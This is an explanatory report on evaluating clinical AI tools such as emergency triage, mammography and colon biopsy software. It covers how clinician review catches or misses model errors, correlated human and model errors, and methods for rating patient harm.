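# Testing the model or testing the whole system: how to evaluate AI tools whose errors clinicians may catch

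## The model, the clinician's review and the care pathway

Clinical AI tools are software products that turn patient information into something a person can act on, such as a probable diagnosis, a marked region on a scan or a suggested level of urgency. Each contains at least one model. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of medical device regulators, defines a model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from new input data. The draft distinguishes the model from the "AI-enabled medical device", which is the product that contains it. In a hospital, the product is part of a care pathway. Someone collects the patient's details, the model produces an output, a clinician usually looks at it, and the patient then gets a bed, has a test or waits.

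Evaluators can test the model alone or the care pathway with the clinician in it. The results can differ a good deal, because a model that makes many mistakes may do little damage if clinicians catch most of them. But if clinicians have stopped looking for mistakes, even a fairly accurate model may do more damage than its accuracy suggests.

### A triage tool and a nurse

Emergency triage sorts arriving patients so that those who need immediate care get it first. Over 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index for this, according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*. Its five levels run from 1, for the most critically ill patients, to 5, for those who are least ill and need the fewest resources. According to *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, a triage nurse chooses a level by judging whether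 the patient may need a life-saving intervention, whether the patient can safely wait for a physician, and how many resources the visit will probably take.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that three US emergency departments have added to this step. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint and active medical problems to estimate the probability of three outcomes: critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery, and admission to hospital. It recommends level 1 or 2 if the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, and otherwise chooses between levels 3, 4 and 5 based on the probability of admission. The nurse sees the recommended level and a short written explanation within seconds, and can assign that level or a different one. Her choice matters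 because staff see high-acuity patients immediately and often send low-acuity patients to a fast-track area, while patients in the middle typically wait longer.

Suppose a hospital installs a tool of this kind, and a 58-year-old woman walks in with nausea, an aching jaw and nearly normal vital signs. The tool proposes level 4, but she is having a heart attack, and a panel of senior clinicians reading her record would put her at level 2. The panel's level is the reference standard, the judgement against which evaluators score all others. The tool has under-triaged her, meaning it rated her as less urgent than the reference standard does. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than the reference standard does.

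The nurse, however, notices that the woman is grey and sweating, which is not among the tool's inputs, and enters level 2. This is an absorbed error, a model error that a later step corrects before it affects care. If the nurse had clicked "confirm", the woman would have gone to the waiting area with the wrong level. The share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects is the catch rate. Reviewers can also introduce errors. If the tool correctly proposes level 2 for the next patient and the nurse changes it to level 4, she has made a wrongful override.

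### Component tests and end-to-end evaluations

In a component test of this tool, evaluators feed it patient records and compare the levels it assigns with the reference standard, without a nurse taking part. A stress test is a component test on cases that the evaluators have chosen or altered to provoke failure, such as heart attacks without chest pain, records with a missing temperature, and patients who play down their symptoms. Such a test is good for finding weaknesses, but its error rate is not the rate a nurse would meet on an ordinary shift, because so many of its cases are difficult.

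An end-to-end evaluation covers the whole system, from the patient's information to the care the patient gets, with the nurse working in her usual setting and at her usual pace. The evaluators score the final level she enters, and may also measure waits, treatment and the patient's outcome.

Either result is hard to interpret without an unaided baseline, which is how often clinicians err on the same cases with no AI tool. *Evaluating Large Language Model-Assisted Emergency Triage* points to several sources of nurses' triage errors, including criteria that leave room for interpretation, differences in training and experience, and anchoring, where an early impression that a patient is stable pulls the nurse towards a less urgent level. If the nurses in the example would have under-triaged the woman with the jaw ache anyway, a tool that under-triages her has failed to help but has not made her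 care worse. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that evaluators record the clinician's own decision before she sees the model's. Once she has seen the model's proposed level, evaluators cannot recover what she would have entered without it.

Harm also needs two terms, potential and actual. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rates potential harm, meaning the foreseeable consequences if someone adopted a recommendation or left out a necessary action. Actual harm is what a patient suffered. The potential harm of the level 4 proposal was severe, but the nurse prevented any actual harm.

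### Where the clinician stands

So far the nurse has looked at every patient. Hospitals and screening programmes do not always set up their tools this way, and the set-up determines which errors a clinician can catch.

A clinician who reviews every output has a chance to catch any error, whether under-triage or over-triage. This arrangement is commonly called human-in-the-loop oversight, which *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes as qualified professionals reviewing the outputs and correcting them where necessary before they influence care. The clinician is most likely to catch an error when she has information that the model lacks, such as the colour of the patient's skin, and least likely when the same feature misleads them both, as a patient's quietness and normal vital signs might. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* notes that human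 arbitration can correct AI errors only when the human readers do not share them.

Time also limits the clinician's review. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) holds that clinicians using software for time-critical decisions might be unable to review the basis of a recommendation independently. Some triage decisions would surely count as time-critical, although Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not settled which decisions do.

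Suppose the hospital now has the nurse assess only flagged cases, which are the patients the tool rates at levels 1 to 3. The tool sends everyone at level 4 or 5 straight to fast track. The nurse can still correct the level of a patient the tool has rated too urgent, but she never sees the woman with the jaw ache or anyone else the tool has wrongly placed at level 4 or 5. Fast-track staff may notice that something is wrong, but only after a delay.

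*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes real versions of this arrangement, called "gate-keeper" designs, in which the software automatically rules very-low-risk mammograms negative and radiologists read the rest. In one variant, the software also automatically recalls the highest-scoring women, so radiologists have no chance to stop false alarms among them either. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* discusses a prostate MRI tool with partial safeguards. It rules out some cases but sends uncertain ones to manual review, and users can override it and pass a scan to a radiologist. This protects patients when the model flags a case as uncertain or a user spots, say, a poor image, but a confident, wrong rule-out on a clean scan still goes through. Evaluators have to follow up the cases that no clinician saw, because the reviewed cases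 include none of these misses.

The order can also be reversed, so that the AI checks the clinician's decision. In triage, the nurse would enter her level first, and a senior nurse would review the case if the tool's level were more urgent. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which worked roughly this way. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled disagreements, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recalling a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers examined the images again with the AI's regions of interest displayed.

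Senior readers in such a scheme can reject the tool's false alarms, but they can't catch a cancer that the first readers and the tool have both missed, because nothing prompts a second look. In that case, the woman still gets the care she would have got without the tool, as long as the first readers work as carefully as they did before it was introduced. The check in GEMINI could also add recalls but not cancel them, so a needless recall by the human readers would still have gone ahead.

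In the remaining arrangement, the tool advises the public directly, with no clinician involved when it gives the advice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) describes symptom checkers and chatbots that direct patients before any clinical involvement. If the woman types her symptoms into one at home and it recommends rest, a clinician has no chance to catch the error before she acts on it. She or her husband may distrust the advice, but neither is a trained reviewer. Over-triage may cause a wasted trip, but it tends to bring a patient to people who can recognise the error, whereas under-triage keeps her away from them. Researchers have stress-tested consumer chatbots on this task. Because there is no clinical review to account for, a component test is closer to a complete evaluation here than in a hospital, though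 it still misses the fact that people do not always follow the advice. The rules also differ. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concentrates on tools for clinicians and leaves device software for patients and caregivers under the agency's existing digital health policies.

### Two opposite mistakes

A model's error rate doesn't measure how often patients are harmed. If a triage tool gets one emergency in five wrong, that doesn't mean it injures one emergency patient in five. The evaluators may have picked hard cases, and nurses may catch many of the errors. Some wrong levels change very little, since a patient assigned level 4 who belonged at level 3 may be treated sooner in fast track. Unaided nurses would also have made some of the same errors. Alamoudi and colleagues therefore treat agreement with a clinician, or the share of urgent cases that a tool detects,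 as proxies for the technical performance of triage and not as direct measures of safety.

A hospital might make the opposite mistake and assume that a tool's errors will do no harm because a nurse is responsible for the final decision. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs, but *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) argues that this rests on the fragile assumption that clinicians can reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems while also caring for patients.

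Clinicians may miss a model's errors for ordinary psychological reasons. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes vigilance decrement, in which people who supervise a highly reliable system grow less watchful and miss its few errors. Improving the model can therefore lower the share of its errors that people catch. AHRQ also lists confirmation bias, since a clinician may look less hard at an output that agrees with what she already suspects. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence that should lead one to reject it. Time pressure and heavy workload, both common for triage nurses, make it worse. The IMDRF draft also lists verification fatigue as a risk, and warns that over-reliance may develop over time and escape notice in testing or early use.

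Review can still be useful, but someone has to set it up so that it can work. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises four conditions from a commentary by Davy van de Sande and two co-authors: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. For the triage nurse, this might mean knowing that the tool has no information about skin colour, having half a minute to look at the patient, not having to defend every override to a manager, and being able to change the triage level before a porter takes the patient away. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* says institutions should specify who reviews, when, with what information and with what power to reverse a decision. *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* likewise does not count the mere presence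 of a clinician as oversight. Yet Amoei and colleagues complain that official guidance rarely specifies where to place the oversight or how to tell whether it is working.

### Why evaluators need both tests

Evaluators can use a component test to learn where and how the model fails, but not what a nurse will do with its output. They can repeat the test on every new version without putting patients at risk. They can also include hundreds of heart attacks without chest pain, while a single department might see only a handful in a year.

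An end-to-end evaluation shows what care patients get with the tool in place, and a comparison group or an unaided baseline shows whether the tool changed that care. Regulators have asked for this kind of evidence. One of the ten principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) is that developers should assess the performance of the human-AI team in the intended setting, not only the device in isolation. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, on AI in cancer pathology, treats reliability as a property of the human-AI system, because the timing of the AI's suggestion, the interface and the rules for escalating a case can determine whether the AI reduces error or amplifies it. For example, showing the nurse the proposed level after she has made her own assessment, instead of before, doesn't change the model but may change how many errors get through.

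Amoei and colleagues illustrate how much the two tests can differ with two models, each 90% accurate. One fails on the same patients as the clinicians, and the other catches what the clinicians miss. A component test that reports only accuracy would rank them equal, but a hospital would be much better off with the second.

Even a good end-to-end result may not hold at another site, with different staffing or with a new version of the tool, and it may depend heavily on experienced nurses who later leave. Rare failures are a harder problem. Amoei and colleagues estimate that if a serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, evaluators need around 1,000 expert-reviewed cases to expect ten examples, and many dangerous presentations are rarer than that. If no woman having a heart attack with jaw pain arrives during the evaluation, the hospital gets no direct evidence of how its tool or its nurse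 would handle such a case.

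## How a model error reaches the patient or is stopped

A hospital can work out on paper what would probably happen to a patient if the tool made a mistake, even if no such case arises during the evaluation. For each kind of mistake the tool could make, evaluators note who could notice it, what that person would have to see or know, how long that would take, and whether anyone could still prevent the harm by then.

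### Drawing the pathway

Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, divide the route to harm into five stages. For the woman with the jaw ache, it might begin with an upstream vulnerability, such as training data that contained few heart attacks without chest pain. The second stage is the model's behaviour, here the level 4 output. The nurse then accepts, questions or ignores that output, the department acts on the level she enters, and the patient is harmed if treatment comes too late. Real events can skip stages or return to earlier ones.

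A correct output can also lead to harm. If a tool rightly puts more patients at level 2 than the department has beds for, some of them will wait anyway. Sebin and Karaman Sebin therefore propose a check at every stage, each with a named owner and something to measure. At the nurse's stage, a hospital might measure how often staff agree with wrong advice and how long they spend verifying it. They say these safeguards still need testing, and they found little evidence so far that governance processes of this kind reduce harm to patients.

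A map for the triage tool might look like the one below. The entries are examples, and a real hospital would have to fill in its own based on its layout and staffing.

| Error by the tool | Who could notice | From what | How soon | Can anyone still prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level too low, patient looks ill | Triage nurse | Skin colour, sweating, breathing | Within a minute, before she enters a level | Yes |
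| Level too low, patient looks well and has normal vital signs | Fast-track or waiting-room staff | Repeat vital signs, a heart tracing, or the patient getting worse | Perhaps an hour or more | Only in part |
| Level too low because someone mistyped the heart rate | Triage nurse | The pulse under her fingers compared with the number on the screen | A minute if she checks, otherwise at the next set of vital signs | Usually |
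| Level too high | The clinician who examines the patient | History and examination | Minutes after the patient reaches a bed | Mostly, for this patient, but others have already waited longer |
| Levels too low for one group of patients after a software update | An analyst | Assigned levels compared with later admissions and deaths | Weeks | Only for later patients |

An error counts as absorbed only if staff catch it before it delays treatment. If fast-track staff spot the heart attack after an hour, a log of corrections would record a catch, but the error has already delayed the patient's treatment. The map also depends on where the hospital places its clinicians. If the triage nurse assesses only flagged cases, the first row no longer includes her.

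Evaluators need a way to find possible errors. *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022) suggests exploring the model's known errors and testing it on subgroups of patients and on adversarial inputs. Reviews of real incidents can reveal more. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the blameless case conferences that surgeons hold after bad outcomes. A review panel reconstructs the event and records what triggered it, how the risk arose, how it affected care, and what the hospital will change. In the paper's triage example, a bystander's reassurance leads the tool to settle on a harmless explanation and rate the patient's case as less urgent than it is. The panel orders tests with similar reassuring remarks and a safeguard that escalates such cases.

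Two reviewers, apparently two of the framework's authors, tried the scheme on five invented cases and agreed on all 20 classifications. None was a triage case, though, and written vignettes leave much less room for disagreement than a real incident with missing logs.

When a team has mapped many possible failures, scoring them can help it decide which to examine first. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team scores each failure for how often it occurs, how severe it is and how easily it escapes detection, then multiplies the three scores. In the paper's simplified example, a wrong prediction from a model that isn't robust gets 3 × 8 × 10 = 240, and one from improper input gets 2 × 5 × 3 = 30. These scores are judgements on a scale, so 240 doesn't mean eight times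 the harm of 30.

### Counting the errors that get through

To estimate actual numbers, evaluators divide patients into classes, each made up of cases that are about equally difficult for the tool and for the nurse. For one class, the calculation is:

**wrong final decisions = cases × [P(model wrong) × (1 − catch rate) + P(model right) × wrongful override rate]**

The first product covers the model's errors that the nurse lets through, and the second covers correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. A component test can measure the probability that the model is wrong. Measuring the other two rates requires separate experiments that observe clinicians working with the tool.

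Suppose a hospital sees 100 heart attacks without chest pain in a year. The tool under-triages half of them, and the nurses correct 30% of those errors but wrongly lower 4% of the tool's correct triage levels. That leaves 37 patients with the wrong level (100 × [0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.04]). The hospital also sees 1,000 emergencies with typical symptoms. The tool is wrong in 10% of these, and the nurses correct 90% of its errors but wrongly override 1% of its correct levels. That leaves 19 patients with the wrong level (1,000 × [0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01]).

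Evaluators then weight each class by how much harm a wrong level does, add up the classes, and compare the total with the total for unaided nurses. The harm weight of 10 means that evaluators consider one missed heart attack as bad as ten of the other errors. All the figures here, including that weight, are invented.

| | Typical emergencies | Heart attacks without chest pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
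| Patients | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Model errors | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Model errors the nurses correct | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| Wrong final levels with the tool | 19 | 37 | 56 |
| Wrong levels by unaided nurses | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| Harm weight | 1 | 10 | |
| Weighted harm with the tool | 19 | 370 | 389 |
| Weighted harm without it | 50 | 300 | 350 |

With the tool, the hospital makes fewer mistakes (56 instead of 80) but does more harm (389 instead of 350), because a larger share of the remaining mistakes involve dangerous cases.

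An evaluator with only the average catch rate would miss this. The nurses corrected 105 of the tool's 150 errors, or 70%. Applying that rate to both classes gives 39 and 17 wrong levels and a weighted harm of 209, so the tool would seem to cut harm by about 40%. The average is misleading because most of the catches come from the easy class. Without chest pain, a heart attack is hard for both the tool and the nurse to recognise, and a wrong level matters most for these patients. Whether the tool actually reduces harm depends on the weight, and at 4 instead of 10 it would do so very slightly.

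Needless upgrades would need their own classes and weights. On a five-level scale, a nurse can also change one wrong level to another. That shouldn't count as a catch, although it may reduce the harm.

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this kind of calculation to computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. For each class of case, its "sequential" model includes the probability that the reader misses a cancer the software has marked, which is the wrongful override rate, and the probability that the reader misses a cancer the software has not marked, which is one minus the catch rate.

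They illustrated the model with made-up but realistic numbers. On easy cancers, the software failed 7% of the time, and the reader missed 14% of them when it succeeded and 18% when it failed. On difficult cancers, the software failed 41% of the time, and the reader missed 40% when it succeeded and 90% when it failed. With nine easy cancers for every difficult one, the reader would miss 18.9% of all cancers.

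Suppose the developers can make the software ten times less likely to fail, but on only one of the two classes. If they choose the easy cancers, which are nine-tenths of the total, the overall miss rate falls only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases when the software fails. If they choose the difficult ones, it falls to 17.1%. Perfect software would still leave it at 16.6% unless the readers changed. A developer who looked only at the software's average accuracy would probably pick the easy cancers.

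The miss rate also depends on the mix of cases in the test. In the same model, if the trial contains 20% difficult cancers instead of the 10% found in practice, the miss rate is 23.5%, with the same software and readers. Evaluators can correct for this by reweighting the classes. They can use stress-test results in the same way, since the error rate within one class may carry over to ordinary care if the cases are similar enough. Strigini and colleagues warn that the correction works only for modest changes, because readers who notice that the software has improved may become less attentive, making the old probabilities invalid.

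### When clinician and model fail on the same patients

People often assume that a second check multiplies safety. If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a clinician in 10%, both should be wrong in only 0.5%. This is true only if their errors are independent. When the two judge separately, with error rates *p* and *q* and a correlation *r* between their errors, the probability that both are wrong is:

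**pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))**

The first term is how often both would be wrong if their errors were independent. The second is the covariance, which measures how much more often the errors coincide than they would by chance. With *p* = 5% and *q* = 10%, the square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds roughly 2 percentage points. The model and the clinician are then both wrong in about 2.5% of cases, five times the rate for independent errors. The clinician is wrong on about half of the cases the model gets wrong, compared with a tenth of all cases.

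The model's and the clinician's errors can be correlated even if neither influences the other. Suppose one case in ten is hard. The model errs on 32% of the hard cases and 2% of the rest, and the clinician errs on 55% and 5%. Within each group, their errors are independent. Overall, the model errs in 5% of cases and the clinician in 10%, so if their errors were also independent overall, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. In fact both are wrong in 1.85%, nearly four times as many, because the hard cases are hard for both.

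Strigini and colleagues included this covariance in their other model, the "parallel" model, in which the reader searches the mammogram alone before looking at the software's marks. Amoei and colleagues describe an earlier software engineering experiment, from 1986, in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

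There is good evidence that readers and software tend to miss the same cancers in mammography. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed a UK trial in which 50 readers judged 180 sets of mammograms, 60 of which contained cancers, once with the software's marks and once without. Without the marks, readers missed 14.0% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly and 57.1% of those it had not. The underlying counts give a correlation of about 0.43 between reader and software errors. Both failed in 14.3% of the judgements about cancers, compared with the 6.2% expected if their errors were independent. The estimate rests on only about 16 cancers that the software missed. The trial's organisers had also deliberately included 20 cancers that routine screening had overlooked, so ordinary screening might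 show a different correlation.

Newer models may miss fewer of the cancers that radiologists miss. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) examined 729 cancers from women whose previous mammogram two Australian radiologists had read as normal. A panel reviewed those earlier mammograms and judged that about a quarter of the cancers had been visible but missed. Two AI models detected 83.0% and 79.8% of these missed cancers, compared with 89.5% and 87.3% of the others. Amoei and colleagues cite this as a partly shared blind spot, which seems right, but the overlap is fairly small because both models found most of the cancers the radiologists had missed.

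In the UK trial, by comparison, the older software failed on 58% of the occasions when an unaided reader missed a cancer and 14% of those when the reader found it. The better of the two newer models failed on 17% of the missed cancers and about 10% of the rest. The investigators chose their cases in very different ways, so this doesn't prove that the overlap between reader and software errors has fallen. Jiang and colleagues had also tuned both models on images from the same collection. Before tuning, the better one failed on 31.5% of the missed cancers.

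Buying a second AI model to check the first may reduce the overlap in errors less than adding a human would. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which physicians' errors differed from language models' errors more than the models' errors differed from one another. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven AI systems on 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed 11 of them, usually in the same way. On one hip X-ray, they all missed the same second fracture. The benchmark consists of edge cases on which such models fail, so it exaggerates how often they would fail together in ordinary work. But it suggests that agreement between two products is weak evidence that either is right.

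### When the clinician sees the answer first

The formula for overlapping errors applies to separate readings, such as the first readings in the GEMINI study, although the final result there also depends on how the senior readers settle each disagreement. A triage nurse who sees "level 4" on the screen before she has made up her mind isn't making a separate reading, so a single *q* can't describe her error rate. She has one rate when the tool is right and another when it is wrong, and either may differ from her rate on the same patients without the tool.

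In the UK trial, unaided readers missed 24.7% of cancers. According to Alberdi and colleagues, they would have missed only 14.3% if they had acted on every correct mark and still found every cancer they found unaided. With the marks, they actually missed 24.2%, so almost none of the potential benefit appeared.

The software affected which cancers readers found, but its effects cancelled out in the average. It tended to make cancers that most readers could find without it easier to detect, and those that more than about 60% of readers missed harder to detect. Researchers who watched readers using the software saw some treat the absence of a mark as a reason not to recall a woman, although its makers had intended the marks only to draw attention to suspicious areas.

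Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues followed this up in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), using 60 cases chosen so that the software had missed 20 of the 30 cancers. Twenty readers saw the software's output and 19 did not. After the investigators removed six cancers that were probably invisible on a mammogram, readers with the software found 61% of the rest and readers without it found 73%. The gap was widest where the software had marked nothing. There, readers with the software found 33% of the cancers and readers without it found 54%.

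The investigators had not assigned readers to the two groups at random, and the readers without the software may have been slightly better to begin with. They did better even on the cancers the software had marked correctly, 90% against 81%, though the difference was not statistically significant. That would not easily explain why the gap was so much larger for unmarked cancers. The readers with the software had also used it before, on cases where it missed far fewer cancers, so they had some reason to trust an image it left unmarked. A nurse whose triage tool is usually right would have a similar reason to trust it.

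The clinician's opinion can also influence the model if the model sees it. In Amoei and colleagues' analysis of 58 cases sampled from a randomised trial, a language model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. A model that checks a nurse's level after reading it may therefore be a less independent check than its designers suppose.

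### Auditing both on the same cases

Amoei and colleagues propose that, before adopting a language model, each hospital measure how often the model and the hospital's clinicians are wrong on the same cases. Clinicians first record their unaided diagnosis and plan for each case. The hospital then runs a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators score both sets of answers against a reference standard chosen in advance. Each case falls into one of four groups: both right, only the model wrong, only the clinician wrong, or both wrong. The cases where only the clinician is wrong show how much the model might help, and those where only the model is wrong show how much it might mislead clinicians.

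In one worked example, a hospital audits 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician's total error rate is 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. The observed 1.5% is about twice that, yet the correlation between their errors is only about 0.10, which many people would dismiss as negligible.

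Under the proposal, a hospital might refuse any model if shared errors occur at more than 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, with a stricter limit for cases where an error could do serious harm. If the confidence interval includes the limit, the hospital has to collect more cases or restrict the model to uses where the overlap in errors is low.

This would be very demanding in practice. By the proposal's arithmetic, a clinician and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. An audit of 1,000 cases can reveal a doubling of shared errors, as in the example, but it would almost never pass a good model. Few hospitals could have experts review 20,000 cases even once, and the proposal would require a new audit after any material change, such as a major software update. A looser limit would be easier to meet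 but would allow more overlap between the clinician's errors and the model's.

The audit also starts with separate readings, so it cannot show how many of the model's errors clinicians would catch once they see its answers. Amoei and colleagues acknowledge this limit and ask hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. They describe their framework as conceptual and have not measured whether errors stay independent in a working clinic. They also know of no hospital that has published the four-way count for its own unaided clinicians and a fixed language model.

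## Deciding what counts as harm and rating it

Evaluations usually get their harm weights from clinicians, who read each error and judge what it would have done to the patient. Their ratings depend heavily on what the evaluators ask them to judge.

### Four quantities that reports often merge

Besides error, potential harm and actual harm, evaluators need to measure added harm, which is the harm patients suffer with the tool minus the harm they would have suffered without it. Added harm can be negative. Of these four measures, it matters most to a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool, and it is the hardest to obtain.

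Studies of medication errors show how much the total depends on which errors are counted. In *Chemotherapeutic errors in hospitalised cancer patients*, staff intercepted 329 of 341 erroneous prescriptions. Pharmacists and physicians then judged what the intercepted errors would have done to patients. They expected no effect from 81.4%, temporary damage from 13.4%, permanent injury from 2.6% and a threat to life from 2.6%. An evaluator could accurately report 341 errors, about 60 potentially harmful errors among those that staff caught, or 12 errors that nobody intercepted.

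Rating actual harm also requires judging whether the error caused it. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* describes panels that reviewed prescribing errors affecting 172 young patients. The panels found evidence of harm in the records of 21, but considered the error a certain cause in only 4, a probable cause in 8 and a possible cause in 9. The harm rate therefore falls from 12% to 2% if only the certain cases count.

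Estimating how much harm a tool adds requires knowing how clinicians perform without it. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* reports 19 slides on which both the model and the pathologist using it made the wrong diagnosis. On five of them, the pathologists had found the cancer when reading without the tool. Those five are the most likely cases of added harm, since the pathologists would probably have got the other 14 wrong anyway.

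Evaluators sometimes use doing nothing as the baseline. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on real questions that physicians had sent to specialists. Following a model's advice directly carried a potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. Even the worst model looks better than inaction, but few of these patients would have received no care at all, so an unaided physician is usually the more useful comparison.

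### How to rate potential harm

Raters need a severity scale with written definitions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used the World Health Organization's five classes (none, mild, moderate, severe and death). Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors*, took a scale from the UK's Royal College of Pathologists that runs from no impact to major harm. It separates minimal from minor harm partly by whether diagnosis or treatment is delayed by more than three months. That cutoff may suit biopsies, but it is far too long for triage, where an hour can matter. A triage panel should set its own time limits before it sees any cases.

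Raters need to record the likelihood of a harm separately from its severity. If they record only the worst conceivable outcome, almost every under-triaged patient with chest pain could die, so nearly all these cases get the same rating. But if they record only the most likely outcome, they miss rare disasters. For the woman with the jaw ache, a rater might write "death, perhaps 1 in 20" and "lasting heart damage, perhaps 1 in 3" (both figures are invented). The form should also record whether the harm is reversible, because a severity rating may not show this. The WHO definition of "severe" includes both permanent loss of function and the need for major treatment, so a patient who needs emergency surgery and recovers fully can get the same rating as one left disabled.

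Raters who look only at what a model recommended will miss most of the serious errors. In the NOHARM benchmark, omissions accounted for more than 80% of severe errors. Wu and colleagues could count omissions because specialists had listed the plausible actions for each case in advance. There were 4,249 actions, each with three ratings. Leaving out a needed test therefore counted against a model, just as recommending a dangerous drug did. *IatroBench* (2026) scores omissions separately, from 0 to 4. In one of its scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 4 while the other five models scored 1 or 2.

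Several people should rate each case separately, preferably from different professions. *Assessing the severity of medication administration errors identified in an observational study* had a physician, a nurse and two pharmacists score 67 errors, and averaged their scores. An average below 3 counted as minor and one above 7 as severe. Averaging is simple, but it can hide a good objection. If three judges give an error 2 and the nurse gives it 10, the average is 4, or "moderate", although the nurse may have noticed something the others overlooked. It's safer to have the judges discuss large disagreements and send those they can't settle to a new judge.

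Evaluators should report how well the raters agreed before any discussion. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa:

**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

A single rater's harm figure doesn't deserve much confidence, because clinicians' agreement on harm can be low once chance is taken into account. If two raters each call 90% of errors harmless, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even if they actually agree on 90%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.44. In the chemotherapy study, kappa ranged from 0.42 among physicians judging lung patients' prescriptions to 0.75 in haematology. Agreement on potential harm was also low among the clinicians in Chen and colleagues' audit of intermediate decisions.

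Knowing the outcome of a case can also bias harm ratings. In *Using case vignettes*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) sent written cases to 191 Dutch doctors and randomly told them of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. When judging the same care of a patient with abdominal pain, 88% called it adequate after a good outcome, 84% with no outcome given and 44% after a bad one. Harm raters also have to estimate likelihood, and doctors told of the bad outcome put its likelihood at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those given no outcome. The effect was smaller in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, where supervisors of trainee GPs scored decisions 5.25 out of 10 after a bad outcome and 6.26 after a good one.

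Raters should therefore see what staff knew at the time, plus the reference diagnosis, but not what happened to the patient. To judge what level 4 could have done to the woman, they need to know that she was having a heart attack, but not whether she died. Evaluators can also mix in clinicians' errors on similar patients and hide whether a tool or a clinician made each decision. This gives them a baseline rated by the same people on the same scale.

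### A colon biopsy tool that missed 7.9% of cases

IGUANA is an algorithm that sorts images of colon and rectal biopsies into normal and abnormal. It is meant to report normal slides without a pathologist looking at them, so nobody in the laboratory would catch a slide it wrongly called normal. Evans and colleagues examined these misses, or false negatives, among 5,054 slides from 2,080 patients in the UK's National Health Service. The tool missed 220 abnormal slides (4.4% of all slides), and 7.9% of patients had at least one missed slide. The percentage of patients is higher because they had more than two slides each on average, and a single miss was enough to count.

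A specialist pathologist and a trainee reviewed the missed slides. A clinical team then read each patient's history, endoscopy findings and records, and rated the harm that would have followed. For 129 patients, the tool had read every colon specimen from the procedure, so the team could judge the whole case. They expected no harm to 114 of these patients (88.4%), minimal harm to 10, minor harm to 3, moderate harm to 1 and major harm to 1. The most serious diagnosis the tool missed was a cancer with an unusual cell type, which appeared on a single slide.

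Most of the protection came from the care pathway. In 40 instances, another biopsy from the same patient had revealed the disease. In 39, the missed tissue was a low-risk polyp that the endoscopist had already removed and that needed nothing further. Another 18 findings were too minor to change anyone's care, and 10 patients were already receiving the right care. Hospitals whose doctors take fewer biopsies or wait for laboratory results before starting treatment might not have the same protection.

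The team also rated every missed slide as if it were the patient's only one, and judged that 57.1% would have caused harm. When they rated whole cases, only 27 of the 177 missed slides (15%) belonged to patients who would have come to harm. The slide-only rating also included patients whose specimens the tool had read only in part, but too few to explain most of the difference. A missed patch of inflammation that looks dangerous on its own can be harmless if another biopsy in the same case shows inflammation too.

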